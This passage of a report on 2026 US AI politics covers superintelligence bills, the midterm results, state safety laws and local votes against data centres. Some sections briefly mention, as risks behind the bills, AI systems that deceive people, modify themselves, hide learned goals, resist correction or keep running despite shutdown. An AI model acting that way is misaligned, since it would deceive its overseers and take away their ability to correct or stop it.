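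An executive order that Trump signed in June lets developers voluntarily share new models with the government before releasing them. The Standard reports that the order rules out mandatory licensing. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not require a licence, but it would make cooperation compulsory, which still conflicts with the president's policy.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, twelve days before the assembly. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

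Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence by the time they introduced the bill. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, which some people would say the best chatbots already do. Under the definition in the press release for the bill's introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human abilities across "most domains". Regulators would still have to decide what counts as a domain and how to measure human ability in it.

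The ban also covers a system capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government, even if it does not outperform people at most tasks. A model that was superb at hacking and biology but poor at everything else might qualify.

The bill also restricts systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring defines superintelligence with a similar list, which includes accelerating AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run despite attempts to shut the system down. That does not match the sponsors' account, and the firm may have been describing the precursors.

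The precursors could matter more in practice than the definition. Sanders and Casar said in their release that AI models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, this part of the bill might apply to existing models, even if superintelligence is decades away.

The pause would take effect first. It would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

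Because the pause is tied to staffing, its length would depend on how quickly the president and the Senate appointed the department's leaders and how much money Congress gave it to hire people. An administration that wanted AI development to resume would have a good reason to staff the department quickly, perhaps with people who favoured light rules. A Congress that wanted a longer pause could withhold the money. The ban on modifying models might also make it harder to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the full text makes an exception for repairs.

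After the pause, a company would have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. These requirements are the bill's clearest difference from the Risk Evaluation Act, which only requires developers to take part in testing. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable.

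People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors call this "the corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. The bill's pause does not depend on one, but the bill names export controls as a way to stop development abroad.

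Current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Why Republicans stayed away

The known sponsors besides Sanders are Casar, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona and Ro Khanna of California, all House Democrats. Crowell & Moring's overview describes emerging bipartisan support for bans on superintelligence but names no Republican who backs this one. Blackburn and Chip Roy spoke at the same assembly as Sanders and Casar eight days before the bill appeared, but neither is a known sponsor.

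Trump made it especially awkward for a Republican to sponsor the bill. The week it was introduced, he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that he would call AI superintelligence from then on, because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. A Republican sponsor would have been joining Sanders, six weeks before an election, in trying to ban something the president had just promised to win.

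The bill's content is probably an obstacle too. Conservatives who want to restrain the technology companies do not necessarily want a new cabinet department that approves their products. Even Brendan Steinhauser, the former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and is already convinced of the danger, did not endorse the ban. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

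Casar answered that no other industry gets to decide for itself how much risk the public should bear. In a statement from Sen. Sanders's office, he said that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". This is a good argument for some regulation, but Steinhauser could accept it and still prefer a different bill.

### What the Democratic victory changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. Every bill in the table will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but the bills will get new numbers and committees will have to start over.

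Democrats will then chair the committees, which could matter a good deal for AI bills. Both the Risk Evaluation Act and Sanders's ban went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. Cruz led the campaign for the moratorium on state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, has written a framework that would require developers to report promptly when they lose control of an AI agent or when a critical safeguard fails.

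The new committee chairs can also investigate without the president's consent. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised to investigate the Trump administration and the chipmaker Nvidia, and other Democrats want AI companies to explain how they disclose safety incidents. Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat, has suggested that Congress would issue a large number of subpoenas.

Passing a law is much harder. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill, so Hawley, Blackburn and Kennedy would not be enough, even if all three agreed on the same text. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

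The incoming leaders have said little about which bill they want. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Ted Lieu had privately suggested a select committee with members from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that by November some of the Democrats in line to lead existing committees were trying to stop such a panel because it would take work away from them. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee on AI but lost the leadership election on 1 December to Schumer, who has not given his view of the idea.

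The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that several drafts were circulating, some of them bipartisan, but that Democrats had no clear consensus on which ideas would go into a final bill. The leading proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules.

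Members who want stricter limits will also have more influence. Sanders told the Senate that week that AI was a national emergency, and he intends to revive his ban in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, would ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until a long list of safeguards is in place. Democrats could use their majority to put these ideas to a vote, but that would do little to win over the Republicans they need to pass anything.

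Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats should align their proposals with the White House's March 2026 framework, which covers children, electricity prices and intellectual property. He added that this might make it hard to convince voters that the law addressed all their concerns. Trump might sign a bill on the framework's terms, but it would do very little for people who worry about losing control of AI.

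Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, was more hopeful and saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". One sign that she may be right is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which two House Democrats and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill, launched in November. It already had more than two dozen members. Solender pointed out that large bipartisan laws tend to follow crises, as the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022 did. But President Biden wanted to sign those laws, while Trump regards most AI regulation as a threat to American industry.

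### How state legislators voted

State legislatures have gone further than Congress, though mostly where Democrats are in charge. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill, and the California Senate gave it final approval in September 2025 by 29 votes to 8. Republicans held ten of the 40 seats, so Democrats didn't need their votes, and the opposition was probably mostly Republican.

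New York's RAISE Act won much more support from both parties. In June 2025 the state Senate passed the bill, which covers safety plans and incident reports, by 58 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it by 119 to 22. The Senate had about 20 Republicans, so nearly all of those who voted must have supported it. But they may have risked little by doing so, since Democrats had the numbers to pass the bill anyway. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor, later negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's before she signed it that December. Illinois, which Democrats also control, has since passed its own safety law, SB 315.

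In Republican states, sponsors faced opposition from their own party. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. Nothing in the committee vote suggested that the bill would fail, but the White House objected, and its opposition was decisive.

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, also defied the administration on AI, with child protection among his main arguments, and he also failed to win over his whole party. In December 2025 he proposed an AI "bill of rights" with parental controls on children's chatbots. The state Senate supported a version of the plan, but the House, which Republicans also control, did not pass it in the regular session of 2026.

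Democrats gained six governorships in November, which will bring their total to 30, and won full control of six more state governments. More laws like California's are likely to follow, but they will not necessarily mean more agreement between the parties.

### Which demands attract both parties

Child safety seems to attract Republicans more easily than limits on AI development do. Blackburn and DeSantis both put children near the centre of their AI proposals, and Hawley wrote the GUARD Act. Sanders's ban has no known Republican sponsor. In March he had also proposed the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would limit AI development less directly, by stopping construction.

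In January 2026 the Senate passed a narrow AI bill, sponsored by Senator Durbin, that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. The victims are identifiable, the harm is easy to understand, and the bill does not restrict what models a company may build. But in August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as having passed only the Senate.

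Agreement on protecting children has not produced a law either. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package built around the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Blackburn wrote together, but the House never voted on the package. House leaders can block a bill that nearly every senator supports, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't block the GUARD Act too.

Republicans have sponsored children's bills, but also two bills that would let officials stop an AI system. Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when an AI system caused certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, or even its use inside the company, if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

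An official would use these powers against a particular system after an incident or when a catastrophe seemed imminent, whereas Sanders's pause would require every company above the threshold to stop at once, whether or not there had been a problem with its system. A Republican can support emergency powers and still say that he wants American companies to move fast. Someone who expects a superintelligent system to resist shutdown may think officials would act too late.

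Both parties also find it easier to act on household electricity bills than on AI itself. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that the only action Congress might plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs of AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill whose sponsors include Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. The bill would also have federal regulators protect consumers from the costs of supplying data centres.

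The most drastic restriction with support from both parties' leaders applies to China. In November Johnson and Jeffries both backed adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with remote access to them. Such a ban could slow Chinese AI development considerably and would cost Nvidia sales, but American laboratories could carry on as before.

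## Local campaigns against data centres

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, buildings full of computers that also store websites and stream films. The biggest can cover the area of three football fields, according to NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026). Local governments control zoning and many building permits, so residents can try to block a data centre without waiting for Congress. Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026) reported that the state had that many before its towns voted on 21 more measures in November 2026.

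The most common complaint is about electricity bills. Data centres use so much power that utilities may have to build new plants and lines, and residents fear they will have to pay for these. A large centre can use up to five million gallons of water a day, according to Common Dreams' *Maine Lawmakers Fail to Override Mills' Data Center Ban Veto*. Its cooling systems and generators are also noisy. Other people object to losing farmland, or to giving tax breaks to some of the world's richest companies. The tax breaks for a centre that Amazon planned in Sunbury, Ohio, could have lasted more than 30 years.

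Some objections are more typical of one side. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) treats the issue as environmental racism and traces much of the opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from an xAI facility. On the right, The Blaze's *Republicans must reject Big Tech land grabs or start losing elections* celebrates voters in conservative Festus, Missouri, who removed four Republican councilmen after they approved a $6 billion project.

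Public opinion turned against data centres within a year. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll by Heatmap, a climate news site, in which the public was evenly split, with 44 per cent in favour of data centres. By August 2026, 75 per cent opposed having one in their community, according to another Heatmap poll cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

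### How an Ohio city banned large data centres

Upper Sandusky is a small city in a heavily Republican farming county in north-west Ohio. In 2025 Smartland Energy proposed a project there worth nearly $1 billion. It wanted to build a 150-megawatt gas power plant on 46 acres and sell the electricity to a data centre on the 100 acres next door. Smartland did not plan to build the data centre itself, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, and any operator would still have needed the city's approval.

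Angela Huffman, a local resident, helped organise the opposition. She runs Farm Action, a group that campaigns against the power of big agricultural companies, and was worried about farmland and local infrastructure. Residents filled public meetings and questioned city officials until Smartland withdrew its zoning request. They then tried to stop the next developer. Lawyers at Conserve Ohio, a statewide coalition, drafted an amendment to the city's charter that would ban data centres using more than 25 megawatts.

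Huffman's account in *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* (Common Dreams) shows how small these campaigns can be. Officials first told the organisers that they needed 155 valid signatures to get the amendment on the ballot. The organisers handed in 301, and the city accepted 192. They then learned that the charter required 212. With hours left, they went out again and finished with 229. In November, nearly 77 per cent of voters approved the ban.

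The majority was so large, in such a Republican area, that many of Trump's supporters must have voted for the amendment. They did not have to agree with environmentalists about anything else. An environmentalist could vote for it because of the gas plant, and a farmer because of the loss of cropland.

In other Ohio cities, officials had already sided with developers. Piqua's commissioners approved a Meta data centre in November 2025. A year later voters removed three of them, including the mayor and vice mayor, and voted two to one to ban data centres. Wilmington's council rezoned about 546 acres in February 2026. Residents needed 1,122 signatures to force a vote and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned the rezoning with about 80 per cent of the vote.

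### Maine's moratorium and the veto

In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centres. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped permits and construction for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 while a state council worked out how to protect electricity customers and the environment. Democratic state representative Melanie Sachs sponsored the bill, which passed with some support from both parties.

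Maine's governor, Janet Mills, a Democrat who was running for the US Senate, vetoed a bill to pause data centres on 24 April. She agreed that a moratorium was appropriate but wanted an exemption for a $550 million project in Jay, where a paper mill had closed in 2023. The developer, Tony McDonald, planned to use the mill's grid connection and less water than the mill had. Local officials wanted the jobs and tax revenue. Legislators had voted down an amendment to exempt the project, and Mills said she would have signed the bill with that exemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

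The project was contentious. Sachs said McDonald had told her it would need 150 to 225 megawatts, well above the 82 megawatts in his agreement with the utility. He replied that the higher figures were only what the utility could supply, according to IT Brew's *After Maine data center moratorium veto, one project expected to move forward* (2026). Emails in O'Connor's *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (2026) show that the developer had also asked for local letters of support to make the veto easier for Mills.

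On 29 April the state House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, far short of the two-thirds needed. Democrats had a narrow majority in the chamber, so most of the 72 were probably Democrats. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group linked to the Koch family, had praised the veto. The alliance between left and right was therefore much weaker in the capital than in towns like Upper Sandusky.

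Dover-Foxcroft, a conservative town in Maine, considered a six-month ban on data centres in September, even though one was unlikely to be built there (O'Connor, 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*). In November, eight Maine towns passed their own restrictions (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*).

After the veto, Mills created an advisory council by executive order, and its final report is due by 29 January 2027. She also signed a law that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives. Nicole Grohoski, a Democratic state senator, has resubmitted the moratorium to the new legislature with the same end date, 1 November 2027. But Sachs has pointed out that an ordinary law introduced next year would not take effect until November 2027. Grohoski's bill would therefore have almost no effect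 unless it passed as an emergency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### The November 2026 ballot results

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). Lundry built the tracker that many reporters used. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported 45 measures and 33 wins for restrictions, because the count was still incomplete the next morning. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 measures, of which 40 went against data centres.

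The tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), counts a No vote on a proposal to allow data centres as a vote to restrict them. There were 13 such proposals and all of them failed, so voters approved 33 restrictions and rejected 13 permissions. (The match with Engadget's early figure is a coincidence.)

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
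| Advisory votes on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary moratoriums, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that do not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| A bond for centres that seek a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

Restrictions won about 73 per cent of the roughly 260,000 votes cast. Mother Jones reported that 77 per cent of voters rejected data centres, but 77 per cent is Lundry's figure for the typical measure, and it gives a village the same weight as a city.

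The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a large data centre was already under construction. The measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved other big industrial projects. It lost by 325 votes to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against it. A councilman feared that the developer would try to take its site, and the tax revenue, out of the city in response (The Straits Times, *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*). Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, disliked the city's wording so much that "even I would’ve voted no".

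Large majorities voted for bans on data centres in both Republican and Democratic areas. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) gives the examples of Edgewater, Florida, which is deeply Republican, and Alhambra, California, which is solidly Democratic. But the local votes are a poor way to compare the two kinds of area, because nearly half were in Ohio and few of the places were large. A CBS News exit poll, which is more useful for this comparison, found that 87 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community.

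The towns that voted were also not typical, because someone there had wanted a vote. Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. In a statewide Ohio poll in October, 55 per cent opposed data centres in their communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Most of the Ohio towns with measures on the ballot voted to restrict data centres by much larger margins.

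### Where national politicians stand

Sanders proposed a national moratorium on data centre construction in a March 2026 bill, and his reasons go well beyond electricity. An analysis he published projected that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in a decade. Trump, by contrast, has called data centres a "cash cow" for the states that accept them, according to The McDowell News' *Data center politics*. He has also said that communities that refuse them will end up "backwards and poor".

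Other Republicans have been less loyal to the industry. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, once boasted that his state was the centre of AI development. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, attacked his record, and by August he wanted to restrict data centres in rural areas and end their tax incentives. Hinojosa still won the election. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown unseated a Republican senator, Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers".

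Republicans used the same attack on Democrats. In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity accused Governor Josh Shapiro of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers, and Shapiro soon imposed new rules on them, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, called his opponent "data center David Crowley", although both men opposed a statewide moratorium. Candidates seem to have attacked opponents who had courted the industry, regardless of party.

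It is hard to tell how many votes this changed. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but in an OpenAI-funded national survey by TrueDot.ai, only 3 per cent considered data centres the most important issue. TrueDot also tested two ways of asking how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced people's votes. In one group, 57 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". In a second group, whose members could first say that there had been no influence, only 33 per cent reported any.

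Washington has responded mostly to complaints about electricity prices, in the White House's March framework and the Senate's energy permitting bill. After the election, an industry group, Infrastructure for America, announced a voluntary pledge to be more open, invest in communities and avoid straining local power and water supplies. If companies keep it, a pledge like this could satisfy people worried about bills, but it offers nothing to people who want less powerful AI.

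### Bills and land, or AI itself

Most opponents of data centres seem to belong to the first group. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills, compared with 15 per cent for harms from AI. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but other evidence supports it. Stockton University found that New Jersey voters were evenly split on data centres nationally, at 40 per cent each, while 65 per cent opposed one in their own town. People who feared losing control of AI would have little reason to object more to a data centre in their own town than to one elsewhere. Huffman, who helped to win the ban in Upper Sandusky, said she does not oppose AI or development in general.

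Lundry concluded that this was "an affordability election" and that data centres were the part of it that voters could see. That is mostly convincing, but it does not fully explain why voters in Wilmington overturned the rezoning after the project had apparently died, or why Dover-Foxcroft considered a ban when no project was likely. McDonald, the developer in Maine, thought part of the opposition to his plans was "fear of AI". But these towns may simply have wanted to keep out the next developer, and McDonald had an obvious motive for calling his critics fearful.

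The case of Jay suggests that better terms or a better site can win local support. The project there combined an abandoned mill and an existing grid connection with new tax revenue for a town that had lost its main employer. But the November results suggest that many opponents elsewhere want more than a fair procedure. Outright bans did much better than rules on reviews and public votes, although some voters may not have realised that those rules concerned data centres.

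Whatever the voters' reasons, their restrictions could slow AI down. The National Law Review expects new data centres to become harder and slower to build. Sunbury's ban, for example, blocked a $2 billion Amazon project. The effect on AI companies is probably modest so far. Projects in Ohio that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and a developer that loses in one town can try another. The restrictions also make existing data centres more valuable, which helps the companies that own them. A 25-megawatt limit also applies equally to centres that stream films and those that train advanced models.

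The local campaigns are still a long way from winning a national moratorium, which would be much harder to avoid than local restrictions. Conserve Ohio wants to put its 25-megawatt limit on data centres into the state constitution. The group needed 413,487 valid signatures by July to get the measure on the 2026 ballot and is now aiming for 2027.

These campaigns have brought new people into politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Annette Singh, a mother in Hilliard, Ohio, who collected signatures for the statewide ban at her book club after Amazon began building near her child's school. It is much less certain whether people like her will support limits on AI itself. They may do so indirectly, by electing politicians who want to restrict both data centres and AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Michigan senator who wants to ban superintelligence, also campaigned against data centres,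 but people who voted for him because of their electricity bills did not necessarily support that ban.

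## Why people with opposed politics make the same demands

The national figures who want limits on AI have explained their reasons in articles, speeches and reports. Ben Cumming, who runs communications at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". Their demands do overlap, but most of the beliefs behind those demands are much older than ChatGPT.

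### From lost factories to superintelligence

Sanders sees AI as a repeat of the free-trade deals of the 1990s. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he recalls that companies promised trade would bring new jobs and higher wages. He opposed NAFTA, the agreement with Canada and Mexico, and believes its real purpose was to let companies close American factories and hire cheaper workers abroad.

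His staff made the economic case in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, a Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee report published in October 2025. They calculated that since 1973 productivity had risen by 150 per cent and corporate profits by more than 370 per cent, while the average worker's real wages had fallen by nearly $30 a week. On this view, AI would speed up a fifty-year trend.

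The report's estimate that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs has a much weaker basis. The staff asked ChatGPT to predict which tasks in the federal government's job descriptions machines could do. Its answer was that machines could replace 89 per cent of fast-food workers and 40 per cent of registered nurses. A chatbot's predictions about tasks are a poor guide to how many people employers will dismiss, and the staff acknowledged "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, criticised the report from a free-market position.

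The remedies in the report's summary would share out the gains from AI but would not limit how powerful it becomes. Sanders wanted a tax on robots and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. He also wanted large companies to give workers at least 20 per cent of their stock and let them elect at least 45 per cent of the board.

Sanders asked for limits on AI after a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton. His Guardian article from late 2025, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, begins with who should be in charge of AI and ends with the possible loss of human control of the planet. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, which he wrote for The Wall Street Journal, starts with jobs and has the scientists' warnings of extinction near the end.

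Sanders's 2026 bill makes more sense if he believes the scientists' warnings about extinction than if he simply added extinction to a programme he already had, because a permanent ban on superintelligence would do little for a cashier whom existing technology can replace. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that union leaders who joined him at a press conference warned about the risks to workers.

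### Citizens, workers and transhumanism

Bannon's public quarrel with Silicon Valley in early 2025 was about immigration. In *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025), an interview from shortly before Trump's second inauguration, he opposed visas for skilled foreign workers, which Elon Musk supported, because "American citizens should come first in everything". He also accused the technology billionaires of not believing in self-government. AI fits both complaints, since a few companies are developing something that could replace American workers without asking the public. AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns his agenda will crush the working* reports that Bannon has also attacked the administration's plans to spend billions on AI infrastructure.

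Bannon also objects on religious grounds. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, he told Jon Stokes, the co-founder of an AI company, that the Holy Spirit makes people in God's image and that "now this is man doing it". In Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025), Joe Allen, the former *War Room* correspondent, said Bannon was not being literal when he called technology billionaires the four horsemen of the apocalypse, but thought he was much more literal about transhumanism being blasphemy.

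Allen's book *Dark Aeon*, quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), describes transhumanism as a merger of people with machines. AI is only part of this. In The Harvard Salient's *An interview with Steve Bannon*, Bannon also worries about gene splicing, robotics, quantum computing, and the decisions parents will face over "enhanced" human beings. A ban on superintelligence would not address many of these concerns.

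Josh Hawley treats transhumanism as a class issue. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he quoted the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite. He argued that if transhumanists want to overcome ordinary human limits, they have no place for farmers and construction workers, who make their living with their bodies. *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), from his Senate office, includes his conclusion that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

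This is an unconvincing account of why companies build AI. Plenty of them just want to sell software, and Hawley himself said that AI serves transhumanist goals whatever its promoters believe. His proposals are more practical. He would reserve most jobs for people, let only humans drive cars and trucks, make companies report when they replace a worker with a machine, and have the government inspect the most advanced systems. Reserving jobs for humans is a stricter limit on automation than anything in the summary of Sanders's report.

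The two senators also disagree about what workers need. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) describes work as a calling through which people earn a place in society. He rejects a universal basic income because he thinks paying a man to do nothing makes his problem worse. Sanders wants people to work fewer hours for the same money. But both could support a law requiring companies to report the jobs they automate.

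### Dignity, dead children and lost control

Religious groups start from a different idea of human worth. In a 2023 resolution on AI, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, said that people have dignity because God made them in his image, regardless of what they do or contribute to society. This view is hard to reconcile with Hawley's claim in his 2025 speech that a man who cannot work is not free.

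Pope Leo XIV linked AI to Catholic teaching on labour. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had addressed the first industrial revolution. He said AI brought new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

Belief in human dignity does not by itself lead to a ban on superintelligence, because someone can think that no machine has a soul and still want better machines. The evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez added a concern about control in a letter to Trump that same month. They supported rapid work on AI tools that could cure diseases, but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Whether anyone can control such machines is a technical question, so the pastors' argument relies partly on computer scientists.

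Other religious conservatives care more about how people use AI than about how capable it is. Rachel Bovard, an organiser of the conference where Hawley spoke, opened it by saying that conservatism is about human dignity, according to WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*. She told Stokes that she welcomed AI as a tool but not as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft. By her standard, a chatbot that a lonely teenager treats as a friend would be wrong even if it weren't very capable, while a superhuman system for designing drugs might be acceptable. A researcher worried about loss of control would probably be more concerned about the drug-design system.

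Bereaved parents have the most direct reason to want limits. Hawley invited the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine to tell a Senate subcommittee about their son, who had confided in ChatGPT for months before his death. His parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from telling them he was struggling. Parents can campaign for safer chatbots without holding any particular view of capitalism or the soul. Most of their demands would be the same even if AI never became more capable. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved Hawley's GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0.

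The AI researchers' argument depends least on political beliefs. Developers train advanced models on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot reliably check what goals a model has learned. A capable model with the wrong goals might hide them or resist correction. If it could also improve itself, people might have little time to notice the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect such a system to kill everyone, probably as a side effect of pursuing some other aim. Many computer scientists reject that forecast, but a socialist and a nationalist can both accept it without changing their politics.

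### "Oligarchs" and other shared words

Sanders and Bannon both attack "oligarchs" and mean many of the same people. Hawley uses the term "technocratic oligarchy". Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, the free-market writer who found he shared Sanders's fears, warned in Blaze Media about "tech oligarchs". These critics disagree about where the oligarchs' power comes from and what is wrong with it.

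| Speaker | Source of the oligarchs' power | Main complaint | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | An economy rigged in their favour | They take the gains from workers and decide AI's future alone | Democratic control, with shares and board seats for workers |
| Bannon | The Democratic Party and Wall Street | They reject self-government and put foreign workers ahead of citizens | Trump's movement should break them |
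| Hawley | Control of people's data and attention | They want experts to rule ordinary people | Binding laws and the right to sue |
| Kendal | Control of AI itself | They shape information and political debate | Constitutional rights built into AI systems |

Bannon told Inskeep that Democrats had no problem with the oligarchs until the oligarchs "surrendered" to Trump. *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes him as saying that the oligarchs have rigged the economy for decades, and in his Guardian article he asks why Trump is helping them. A mixed audience can therefore applaud the word "oligarchs" while blaming different parties. Stokes adds that the label groups men who are feuding with each other, including some, such as Peter Thiel, who think of themselves as opponents of Big Tech.

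Bannon and Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing economist and former Greek finance minister, also mean different things by "techno-feudalism". Varoufakis's complaint is about money. Livingston explains in *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism* that Varoufakis thinks online platforms collect rent from users who produce valuable data without being paid. Bannon uses the term for rule by people who do not believe in self-government. Paying users for their data would therefore address Varoufakis's complaint better than Bannon's.

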